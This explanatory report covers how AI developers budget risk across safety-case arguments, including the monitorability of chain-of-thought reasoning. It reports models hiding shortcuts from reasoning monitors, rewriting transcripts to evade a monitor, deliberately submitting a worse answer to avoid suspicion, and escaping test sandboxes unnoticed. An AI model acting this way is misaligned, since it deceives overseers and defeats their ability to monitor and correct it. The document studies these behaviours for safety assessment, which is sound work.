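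Suppose ordinary tests missed a dangerous biology ability in 20% of models and a dangerous cyber ability in 20%. Among 50 models, the tests would miss both abilities in about two if the misses were independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 50), and in ten if they always occurred together. Versions of the same model probably share many weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than separate models, and a convincing study would need several developers to take part.

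A second experiment would show whether fine-tuning a model on one dangerous field also recovers ability hidden in another, and whether harmless examples can start recovery. Researchers would train models to hide ability in both biology and cyber, using safe stand-ins for the most dangerous material. They would then fine-tune some copies on biology, some on cyber and some on harmless tasks, and test every copy in both fields.

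The results would replace a guess in the running example, where the developer assumes that if elicitation fails for biology, which has a 3% chance, it also fails for cyber. If the study found that cyber elicitation failed in only half of such cases, the chance of both failing would be 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%. That is half the figure in the example, but still about seventeen times the 0.09% for independent failures. The estimate would still miss any abilities that the stronger effort also failed to bring out, such as those that require a technique nobody had thought of.

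## What happened when claims about training proved wrong?

Safety arguments depend on tests and on what a developer says about how it trained the model. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, and the developer may be mistaken. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed some of its models' written reasoning to the code that computes rewards in training, which the company tries to prevent. The error affected three models and weakened both halves of the sabotage argument, because auditors and monitors read that reasoning.

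Nobody has measured how much risk this error added. The best evidence of the effects such an error can have comes from a similar accident at Google, where researchers tracked a model's reasoning through a training run.

### Why developers avoid grading written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task.

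Suppose the task is to write software that passes some tests, and the model notes in its reasoning that it will copy the expected answers into the code. If the scorer reads that note and lowers the score, the model can score better next time either by writing a real solution or by copying the answers and leaving out the note. Both get the same score, and leaving out the note may well be easier to learn.

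Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning gives overseers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave, though they will miss some cases. The researchers warn that this chance may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how each training decision affects it.

In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers took transcripts of shortcuts that the company's training monitor reliably caught and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With one attempt, the model never got a shortcut below the level that Anthropic would have treated as a severe issue. When it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of the shortcuts. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh, but that judgment relies on the company's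 claim that it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

### An accidental penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage from Google's full safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

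Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the figures imply the following for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
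|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |

The number of shortcuts had risen by a quarter, and silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would have seen a fall of about 10%. Counting words about shortcuts would have shown the 61% fall and suggested that the problem was mostly solved. The two falls differ because a model can still admit to a shortcut while writing much less about it.

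In a comparable Google run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### The error at Anthropic

Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity, with two exceptions. The first is that it had selected some example transcripts from earlier models using filters that could read the reasoning. The second is the technical error, which for Mythos Preview gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems.

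The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview and the share may have been different for the other two. Anthropic's February report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, partly on the premise that training had not rewarded concealment. That premise was already in doubt when the company published the report, and the public learned of the error about two months later. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says the error went unnoticed "for a long time" but gives no dates.

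In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already reported a separate and much smaller error. According to Redwood Research, that error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Readers of that disclosure could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had looked for such errors and found only a trivial one.

Redwood Research describes an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was visible to the scoring process too. This seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning.

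Correcting the code does not undo whatever the affected models learned, and later models may inherit it. Anthropic begins training a new model partly on reasoning transcripts from earlier models. Those models were trained the same way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could therefore have learned to omit such content even if its own training contained no error.

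### How far the error reached

Anthropic's argument relies on the claim that a model can't do much step-by-step thinking about a subject it leaves out of its written reasoning. Complicated sabotage would therefore tend to leave traces in that reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on models being candid, and Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons.

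The error does not affect some of the evidence for this claim. Researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so its choice of words probably carried no hidden useful information. This result holds however the model was trained, because the test was run on the finished model.

The evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets is more vulnerable to the error. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error affected how well the model can keep information out of its reasoning, and both halves of the sabotage argument depend on the model doing this poorly.

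Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably did not deliberately underperform on tests of covert ability, because a well-judged strategy of that kind would have left some related reasoning in the transcripts. Readable reasoning can reveal motives that don't show up in a score. For example, in one test of AI research skill, the model had several answers that were unfairly good and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

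The error could also slightly weaken the biology case through this last argument, because that case relies partly on the sabotage chapter to justify trusting the test scores.

Anthropic's monitoring tests also suggest that the damage is limited. In one test, researchers took the reasoning a model had written while working on a secret side task and removed every direct discussion of the secret goal. A monitor given the edited reasoning still flagged 97% of the transcripts. In another, a monitor that could see the whole conversation caught 94% of the model's attempts when the model wrote no extended reasoning, compared with 97% when it did. But the secret goal was again in the instructions, and a model with its own hidden aim might leave fewer clues.

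### Was it a serious failure?

Anthropic groups the exposed reasoning with other errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks for a model at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but says they reflect a standard of rigor that would be too low for more capable models.

Redwood Research agrees that the direct harm is small for now. Its main complaint is that Anthropic should have changed its methods to prevent a recurrence after finding one error of this type in Opus 4.6. A much larger one was present in both that model and the next. If a company can't be sure that it trained a model as planned, outsiders have less reason to trust the rest of its safety assessment. The problem is likely to grow as developers hand more of this work to AI systems that may be careless or untrustworthy.

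The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of the samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is

0.92^100 = 0.02%.

The reader would also have to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, and Redwood Research suspects that miscommunication may have played a part. A check of the same size would have missed the smaller error about 99% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects one sample in 10,000 requires about 30,000 samples, too many for a person to read. Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it admits to speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

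The 8% may overstate how much training went wrong, because exposing the reasoning to the scorer matters only where it can affect the score. For an office task, a program might check only whether a spreadsheet contains the right totals, and it would give the same score whatever the reasoning says. But in some of the affected episodes the scorer was a preference model, which is trained to judge how good a response is and could easily mark down an open plan to cheat. The number of episodes scored this way is missing.

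Redwood Research guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to put less of their thinking into their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from answers very sharply, and sometimes reason in the answer itself. Training has to grade the answer, so it may indirectly teach them what to leave out of their reasoning. Anthropic mentions the same possibility. If this is right, fixing the reward code would remove only a small part of the problem, and the premise that training did not reward concealment would be doubtful even for a model trained without technical errors.

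Redwood Research also expects that grading the reasoning mostly changes a model's habits. The model stops writing down thoughts it doesn't need to, but it doesn't get much better at solving hard problems without writing. On this view, the error only slightly weakens the argument about complicated sabotage, because such sabotage still needs written steps. It weakens arguments about simple misconduct more, because misconduct such as quietly doing poor work on a safety project may need few written steps or none.

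### Can other evidence take the place of readable reasoning?

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing visible reasoning would therefore weaken a safety case that relies on monitoring.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网, gives the main figures from a test in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach). A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all of them. AISI was testing a pre-release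 version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Models can also do increasingly more without writing anything down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Anthropic's narrower claim, that serious planning has to appear in the text, covers fewer tasks as this figure rises.

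Models can become harder to monitor even if nobody makes a mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, and finds that ordinary progress reduces it. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. A premise about readable reasoning that was true of one model may therefore be false of its successor, even if the developer trains both exactly as it says it does.

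Developers may not notice when a claim about training proves wrong. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model in his comparison, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor, and it helped in every case. If a developer adopted the method, every argument that relies on reading the model's reasoning would depend on the same new claim about training, that the extra stage had worked.

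### How much risk did the errors add?

The cases at Anthropic and Google show that one false premise about training can affect several arguments and several models at once, but they give almost no basis for quantifying the extra risk. Google's figures describe shortcuts in one small run with a direct penalty. Anthropic's error exposed reasoning to scorers that may or may not have reacted to it, on a different model and different tasks, so multiplying Anthropic's 8% by Google's fourfold increase in silent shortcuts would be meaningless.

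A real estimate would require knowing how much less often the model writes down a harmful plan because of the error, how many more plans the monitors miss as a result, and how likely the model is to have a harmful plan at all. If that last probability is close to zero, poor monitoring adds very little risk. But auditors judged it partly by reading the same reasoning, so the error also makes the most reassuring number in the calculation less certain.

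Researchers could measure the first of these quantities by training two copies of a small model on the same tasks, letting the reward code see the reasoning of only one, and comparing how often each mentions a shortcut it takes. An easier check would use the fact that the error affected only three kinds of task. If Mythos Preview is better at keeping things out of its reasoning in office work than in software engineering, and older models show no such gap, the error probably had an effect.

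It is also hard to say how often claims about training turn out to be false. The three affected Claude models share one piece of faulty code, so they count as roughly one failure of Anthropic's process rather than three. Redwood Research lists two other incidents at the company. Nobody knows how many similar errors other developers have missed or not disclosed, and a company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Even so, a developer who had put the chance of such a mistake at 3%, the figure for elicitation in the running example, would now have good reason to raise that estimate.

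## How should doubt about a shared assumption enter the budget?

A developer can give a shared assumption its own line in the risk budget, equal to the chance that the assumption is false times the total risk if it is false. This avoids leaving the doubt out, which in the running example gives a total of 0.4% instead of 0.988%. It also avoids counting the same doubt several times, which can make an acceptable deployment look far too dangerous.

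### A risk figure assumes that its argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability comes from the same two-part sum that gave 0.247% for each threat in the running example. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound,

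P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the report's figure more precise would be almost worthless.

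The correction is much smaller in the running example, where it multiplies the total by about 2.5. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument matters most when the argument gives a very low probability. If the developer reduced each conditional bound from 0.1% to one in a million, the expected total would still be 0.6%, almost all of it from doubt about the elicitation method.

*Probing the Improbable* argues that doubt about an argument should push a very low risk estimate upwards, even though a flawed argument could also have overstated the risk, because the true risk can't be much lower than the estimate. A developer that sets a 0.1% bound on a threat's risk can have overestimated it by at most 0.1 percentage points, but could have underestimated it by fifty times that amount or more.

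To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also discuss a safety analysis that put the risk of a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

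That analysis did contain a flaw. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate was lower than the original. These examples come from other fields and are weak evidence of the exact failure rate of capability elicitation, but they make 3% look unremarkable for such a new method.

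*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies the same formula to safety cases. A developer can apply it to each threat separately or once to all four together. Both ways give a total of 0.988%, but only the second shows how much of that total depends on a single assumption.

### A separate line in the budget

If the elicitation method does not work, the four risks of 5% add up to 20%. The budget then looks like this:

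| Budget line | Calculation | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| The four threats, if the method works | 97% × 0.4% | 0.388% |
| The four threats, if it does not | 3% × 20% | 0.600% |
| Total | | 0.988% |

The separate line shows where more work would help most. Halving the chance that the method fails, from 3% to 1.5%, lowers the total to 0.694%. Halving all four conditional bounds lowers it only to 0.794% and would probably take four teams instead of one. Without the separate line, each team sees only a total of 0.247% for its own threat, of which 0.15 percentage points come from a doubt that nobody in particular is responsible for.

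Barrett and colleagues propose that developers decide which doubts to investigate first by weighing how likely each doubt is to be correct, how much it would affect confidence in the safety case, and how much effort it would take to settle. Their method treats doubts as independent, so to use it on a shared assumption, the developer should add up the doubt's effects on every threat argument that needs the assumption. Added up this way, a doubt that looks minor in the biology chapter may be the largest item in the budget.

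The line also gives a break-even value, which is the highest chance of failure that the budget can accommodate. If p is the chance that the method fails,

total = 0.4% + p × (20% − 0.4%) = 0.4% + p × 19.6%.

The total reaches 1% when p = 0.6 / 19.6 = 3.06%, which puts the developer's estimate of 3% just under the limit. Nobody can distinguish a 3% doubt from a 3.1% doubt, so the developer should not take much comfort from being under budget.

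### Counting one doubt several times

When developers add the separate line, they have to take the same doubt out of the lines for the individual threats. If they leave each threat at its full 0.247% and add 0.6% for the method, the total comes to 1.588%, which counts the 0.6% twice.

A cautious reviewer might make a larger error by assuming that catastrophe is certain if the method fails. Charged to every threat, this assumption gives each one a risk of

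97% × 0.1% + 3% × 100% = 3.1%,

and a total of 12.4%. Charged once, it gives 97% × 0.4% + 3% × 100% = 3.4%.

The 12.4% would be the correct expected total if the method's failure made all four catastrophes certain, because all four would then occur in the same 3% of cases. But a reviewer who means only that failure would certainly lead to at least one catastrophe should add the 3% only once, no matter how many threat arguments rely on the method.

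Even the 3.4% is pessimistic, because it assumes that a failed method always leads to catastrophe. In the running example, the probability of at least one catastrophe after a failure is 18.5%. Assuming certain catastrophe may be sensible if nobody can estimate what would follow a failure, but the developer should then label the result as a bounding estimate. To stay within a 1% budget under that assumption, the developer would have to show that the method's probability of failure is at most 0.6%.

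### When threats share only part of the doubt

Some reasons to doubt an elicitation method apply to every threat and others to only one. To separate them, a developer could borrow a distinction that Ord and colleagues make between an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general account that the argument relies on, the model applies it to a particular case, and the calculations produce the number. In their notation, the chance that all three are adequate is

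P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C),

on the assumption that arithmetic slips have nothing to do with whether the theory or the model is right.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows that a model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's components. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

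For capability tests, the theory might be that an AI system that fails realistic tasks could not help with real ones. The model would be the choice of tasks, prompts and tools, and the calculations would be the scoring. If the developer is 99% confident in the theory, 98.5% confident in the choice of tests given the theory, and 99.5% confident in the scoring, overall confidence is 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.995 = 97.0%. A mistaken theory would probably affect all four threats. Badly chosen virology questions would affect only one, and a bug in the scoring code would affect every test that uses the code.

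In the earlier partly shared case, one percentage point of each 3% doubt came from a common flaw and two from flaws specific to each threat. The budget for that case has three lines:

| Budget line | Calculation | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threats whose bounds hold | 4 × 97% × 0.1% | 0.388% |
| Flaws specific to one threat | 4 × 2% × 5% | 0.400% |
| The common flaw | 1% × 20% | 0.200% |
| Total | | 0.988% |

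Ruling out the common flaw would lower the total by about 0.19 percentage points. Ruling out the flaw specific to one threat argument would lower it by about half as much, even though that flaw is twice as likely.

### A small Bayesian network

A common flaw need not make every bound fail, and a Bayesian network can represent this.

In the simplest network for the running example, one node stands for the elicitation method and has an arrow to each of the four bounds. Suppose the method has a serious flaw with a probability of 4%. If it does, each bound fails with a probability of 51%, and if it does not, with a probability of 1%. Once we know whether the method is flawed, the bounds fail independently. The odd figure of 51% keeps the doubt about each bound at its original level:

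4% × 51% + 96% × 1% = 2.04% + 0.96% = 3%.

The expected total is still 0.988%. The chance that at least one bound fails is 7.6%, between the 3% for a fully shared assumption and the 11.5% for four separate ones. The chance that all four fail is 0.27%.

The network also shows how news about one threat should affect the others. If the developer learns that the cyber bound is wrong, the chance that the method is flawed rises from 4% to

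2.04% / 3% = 68%.

The chance that the biology bound is wrong then rises from 3% to 68% × 51% + 32% × 1% = 35%. If a thorough study instead confirms the cyber bound, that chance falls only from 3% to 2%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) credits Judea Pearl with developing Bayesian networks and describes two advantages they have for modeling AI risk. They make the dependence between events explicit, whereas some simpler models treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They also let analysts update estimates as new test results or incidents come in. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each of its risk scenarios as a Bayesian network, partly to make its assumptions clear.

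Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software testing depends on a shared assumption. Programmers write software to match a specification, and testers use the same specification to build an oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, both the software and the oracle may be wrong, and faulty software can pass its tests. The network, run with invented numbers, showed that the oracle was a weak point and that checking how well the specification could be tested made it much less likely that faulty software would pass.

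The main drawback of such networks is the number of probabilities they need. A claim that depends on n yes-or-no premises needs one for each combination, or 2ⁿ. Anthropic's sabotage argument relies at least partly on nine shared premises, which would take 512 probabilities. Barrett and colleagues mention a shortcut, the noisy operator. In one version, each false premise has its own chance of making the bound fail, independently of the others, so nine premises need only nine numbers. The shortcut would be wrong if two premises mattered only in combination, for example if an error in training did harm only when the monitor also missed its effects.

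Bloomfield and Rushby warn that software cannot derive a useful network from a safety case, because the case does not record how its claims depend on each other. They suggest that just drawing the network, which requires someone to work out those dependencies, can show whether they are complex enough to need one.

### When nobody knows the dependence

Developers may not know how four doubts are related. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) criticize the habit of assuming independence in such cases and recommend calculating the full range of results possible under any kind of dependence.

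For probabilities of events, this range comes from the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Picture each doubt as a shape whose area is its probability. The shapes can overlap completely, partly or not at all, but their areas are fixed. For doubts with probabilities d₁ to dₙ:

- The probability that all are true is at most the smallest d. It is at least d₁ + … + dₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.
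- The probability that at least one is true is at least the largest d and at most d₁ + … + dₙ, or 1 if that is smaller.

With four doubts of 3%, the probability that all four bounds fail is between 0 and 3%, and the probability that at least one fails is between 3% and 12%. The 12% limit is slightly above the 11.5% for independent doubts because it allows for doubts that exclude each other. Doubts could come close to excluding each other if a developer had one small team of expert testers, so that more time on biology meant less time on cyber. If the developer can show that the failure of one bound never makes failure of the others less likely, the upper limit falls to 11.5%.

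None of this changes the expected total, but dependence between two safeguards against the same threat does. The filter and the monitor in the earlier example each have a 3% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is between 0 and 3%, and the risk from biological misuse is between 0 and 0.3%. The earlier figure of 0.009%, which assumed independent failures, is very near the bottom of that range. A developer with no evidence about the dependence should enter 0.3%, which exceeds the 0.25% allotted to biological misuse. To meet the allotment, the developer would have to show that the chance of both safeguards failing is at most 2.5%, which is far easier than showing that they are independent.

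*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain quantities. The analyst sets upper and lower limits on each input's probability distribution, and a computer searches every way of combining the inputs that respects those limits. In a worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence between the inputs gave a misleadingly narrow range of outcomes.

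### How much confidence does each part need?

So far, we have treated each doubt as adding some risk. In many safety cases, though, a single false claim removes all support for the conclusion, and the developer wants to know how confident to be that every claim holds. The same Fréchet bounds apply to that confidence.

Assurance 2.0 is a method by Bloomfield and Rushby for building and checking safety cases. Reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and deal with any defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, before they calculate how confident to be in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to one fragment of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer could take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-assisted attack. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within the next five, and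 the system has to go offline within one more. Each of these three claims needs evidence and a supporting side-claim, and another side-claim connects all three to the conclusion, so the argument has seven parts.

Barrett and colleagues combined the seven parts in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven confidences, and the sum of doubts method subtracts the seven doubts from 100%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer needs 99.270% confidence in each part under the product method and 99.286% under the sum of doubts method. Barrett and colleagues consider such figures extremely difficult to reach, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

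They also incorrectly state that the sum of doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact when no two doubts can be true at once. For independent doubts, the exact answer is the product of the confidences in the claims, which can differ widely from the sum-of-doubts result. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three main claims, the product is 22% and the sum of doubts gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby correctly describe the sum of doubts as a Fréchet bound that requires no assumption about dependence, so it never overstates confidence in the conclusion.

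The 99.3% requirement therefore depends on how the seven doubts are related:

| Relation between the seven doubts | Confidence needed in each part for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each part has 95% |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 99.286% | 65% |
| They are independent | 99.270% | 70% |
| They are all the same doubt | 95% | 95% |

If all seven parts could fail only because of one shared mistake, 95% confidence in each would be enough. This fragment is probably somewhere in between. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, team and research findings may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. But having something in common isn't enough to justify the lower requirement, which applies only if no part could fail for a separate reason.

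Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the fragment and found that the product is exactly right for its three main claims, for a different reason. Each step depends on the one before, since nobody can respond to an attack that monitoring has missed. The correct formula is therefore

P(detection) × P(revision given detection) × P(removal given detection and revision).

The original estimates were already conditional in this way, so multiplying them does not assume independence. If the shared assumption were the only source of doubt about the three claims, the second and third factors would be 100%, because successful detection would show that the assumption was true.

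Both methods also produce lower confidence for more thorough safety cases. Suppose a developer is 97% confident in an elicitation method and splits the claim that it works into ten smaller claims, all with the same 3% doubt. The product method lowers overall confidence to 74% and the sum of doubts lowers it to 70%, although the developer has learned nothing about the method. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, partly because the results are always very low for large arguments. They still consider both useful for finding weak points, and the sum of doubts remains a safe choice when nobody can justify a less cautious one.

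### What can guesses decide?

The 3% and the 5% in the running example are guesses, and a real developer's figures would also rest largely on judgement. Many practitioners distrust such numbers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, few of the people interviewed or surveyed about safety cases showed much enthusiasm for quantifying confidence. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

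Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Counting defeaters is an alternative to both words and probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, the Baconian probability, which gives the number of defeaters reviewers have resolved out of the total they have identified. A score of seven out of eight is easy to check, but it does not fit into a risk budget. It also hides shared assumptions, because the unresolved defeater could affect one threat or all four.

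A more modest way to use numbers is to calculate a break-even value and judge only whether the chance that an assumption is false is above or below it. Ord and colleagues used one to assess the Large Hadron Collider, with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so the probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They did not know the true probability, but thought it would be overly bold to assume it was that low without a substantial argument. They concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

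The developer in the running example can make a table of the same kind. For each chance that the elicitation method fails, it gives the highest risk per threat after a failure that still keeps the total within 1%:

| Chance that the method fails | Highest tolerable risk per threat if it does |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.1% |
| 3% | 5.1% |
| 6% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.85% |

Two experts can disagree about how likely the method is to fail and how much risk each threat would carry if it did, yet still reach the same decision. One might put these numbers at 1% and 15%, and the other at 10% and 1.5%. Their totals are 0.996% and 0.96%, both just within the budget.

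Experts can also give ranges. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly because they can use plausible ranges from experts and don't need a history of catastrophes. If the chance of failure is between 1% and 6%, and the risk per threat after a failure is between 2% and 10%, the expected total is between 0.48% and 2.8%. Since that range extends well above 1%, the developer can't yet claim to be within budget. If the whole range were below 1%, the developer could proceed without knowing either number precisely.

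Estimates can also share an assumption because they come from the same source. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts usually gives estimates and then revises them after seeing one another's reasoning. Their version uses language models in place of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat. But if one language model estimated the chance of failure for every threat, a general optimistic bias would make every line of the budget too low.

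Ord and colleagues consider a reader who doubts the formula itself. This reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The reader's own estimate should then be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

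A developer can also use rough numbers to see when more work on individual threats would be pointless. If the total risk is 20% when the elicitation method fails, a 5% chance of failure uses up the whole 1% budget, even if the four conditional bounds are zero. A developer who thinks the chance could be 6% has to find a better method, add safeguards that work even when the tests have underestimated the model, or delay the release.

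## Can different kinds of evidence make the arguments less dependent?

Different kinds of evidence can lower the expected total, but only if they support the same bound. Using a different method for each threat keeps one mistake from invalidating all four bounds, but each bound is as doubtful as before, so the expected total stays the same. Giving each bound a second line of evidence lowers the expected total, because a bound then fails only if both lines are wrong. Experiments with computer programs and AI graders suggest that joint failures are much more common than they would be if the lines were independent.

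### Separate methods or second evidence lines

In the running example, whether or not the bounds fail together,

expected total = 0.4% + 19.6% × (chance that a given bound fails).

Using a different method for each threat leaves that chance at 3% and the expected total at 0.988%. Suppose the developer also adds a second line of evidence to each bound, such as a trial with human experts, and either line would justify the bound by itself. If each line has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.09%, and the expected total falls to 0.4% + 19.6% × 0.09% = 0.418%.

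| Design | Methods needed | Expected total | At least one bound fails | All four bounds fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method for all four threats | 1 | 0.988% | 3% | 3% |
| A different method for each threat | 4 | 0.988% | 11.5% | 0.00008% |
| Two methods, each covering all four threats | 2 | 0.418% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| One method for all four, plus a different second line for each | 5 | 0.418% | 0.34% | 0.000002% |

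Two methods that each cover every threat give a lower expected total than four separate methods, make it less likely that any bound fails, and require half as many methods to be developed. Four separate methods are better only in making it less likely that all four bounds fail. The last two rows assume that the two lines of evidence for a threat fail independently, which is probably not true of real evidence.

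A second line of evidence also has to be an alternative to the first if it is to serve as a backup. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, where either piece of evidence supports the whole claim, from complementary ones, where each piece covers only part of it. Suppose one test measures what a model knows about viruses and another measures whether it can guide laboratory work. If an attacker would need both kinds of help, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so the tests are alternatives. If either kind of help would be dangerous alone, the tests are complementary, and both have to be right.

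### Two legs for one claim

Engineers call an argument multi-legged when it supports one claim with several lines of evidence. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to support a claim about the software in the station's main protection system. Engineers had used such arguments for years without a formal theory. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) began to develop one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

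In one of their examples, an engineer wants to claim that some software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Running 4,603 test demands without a failure gives 99% confidence in the claim if the tests represent real use. If the engineer is only 99% sure that they do, and cautiously treats the claim as false if they don't, the doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the added doubt.

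A second leg can remove some of it. Suppose each leg leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If r is the chance that both assumptions are false, a cautious estimate is

doubt = 10% × (1 − r) + r.

One leg alone gives 81% confidence. With two legs, confidence depends on r, the probability that both assumptions are false. It is 89.1% if r is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, and 85.5% if r is 5%. If the assumptions are always false together, r is 10% and the second leg adds no confidence.

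Under this formula, two sound legs provide no more confidence than one, so confidence can't exceed 90%. Legs of different kinds can allow higher confidence. If a mathematical proof replaces one of the two sets of tests and the assumptions are independent, confidence rises to 98.1%, because a valid proof leaves no statistical doubt.

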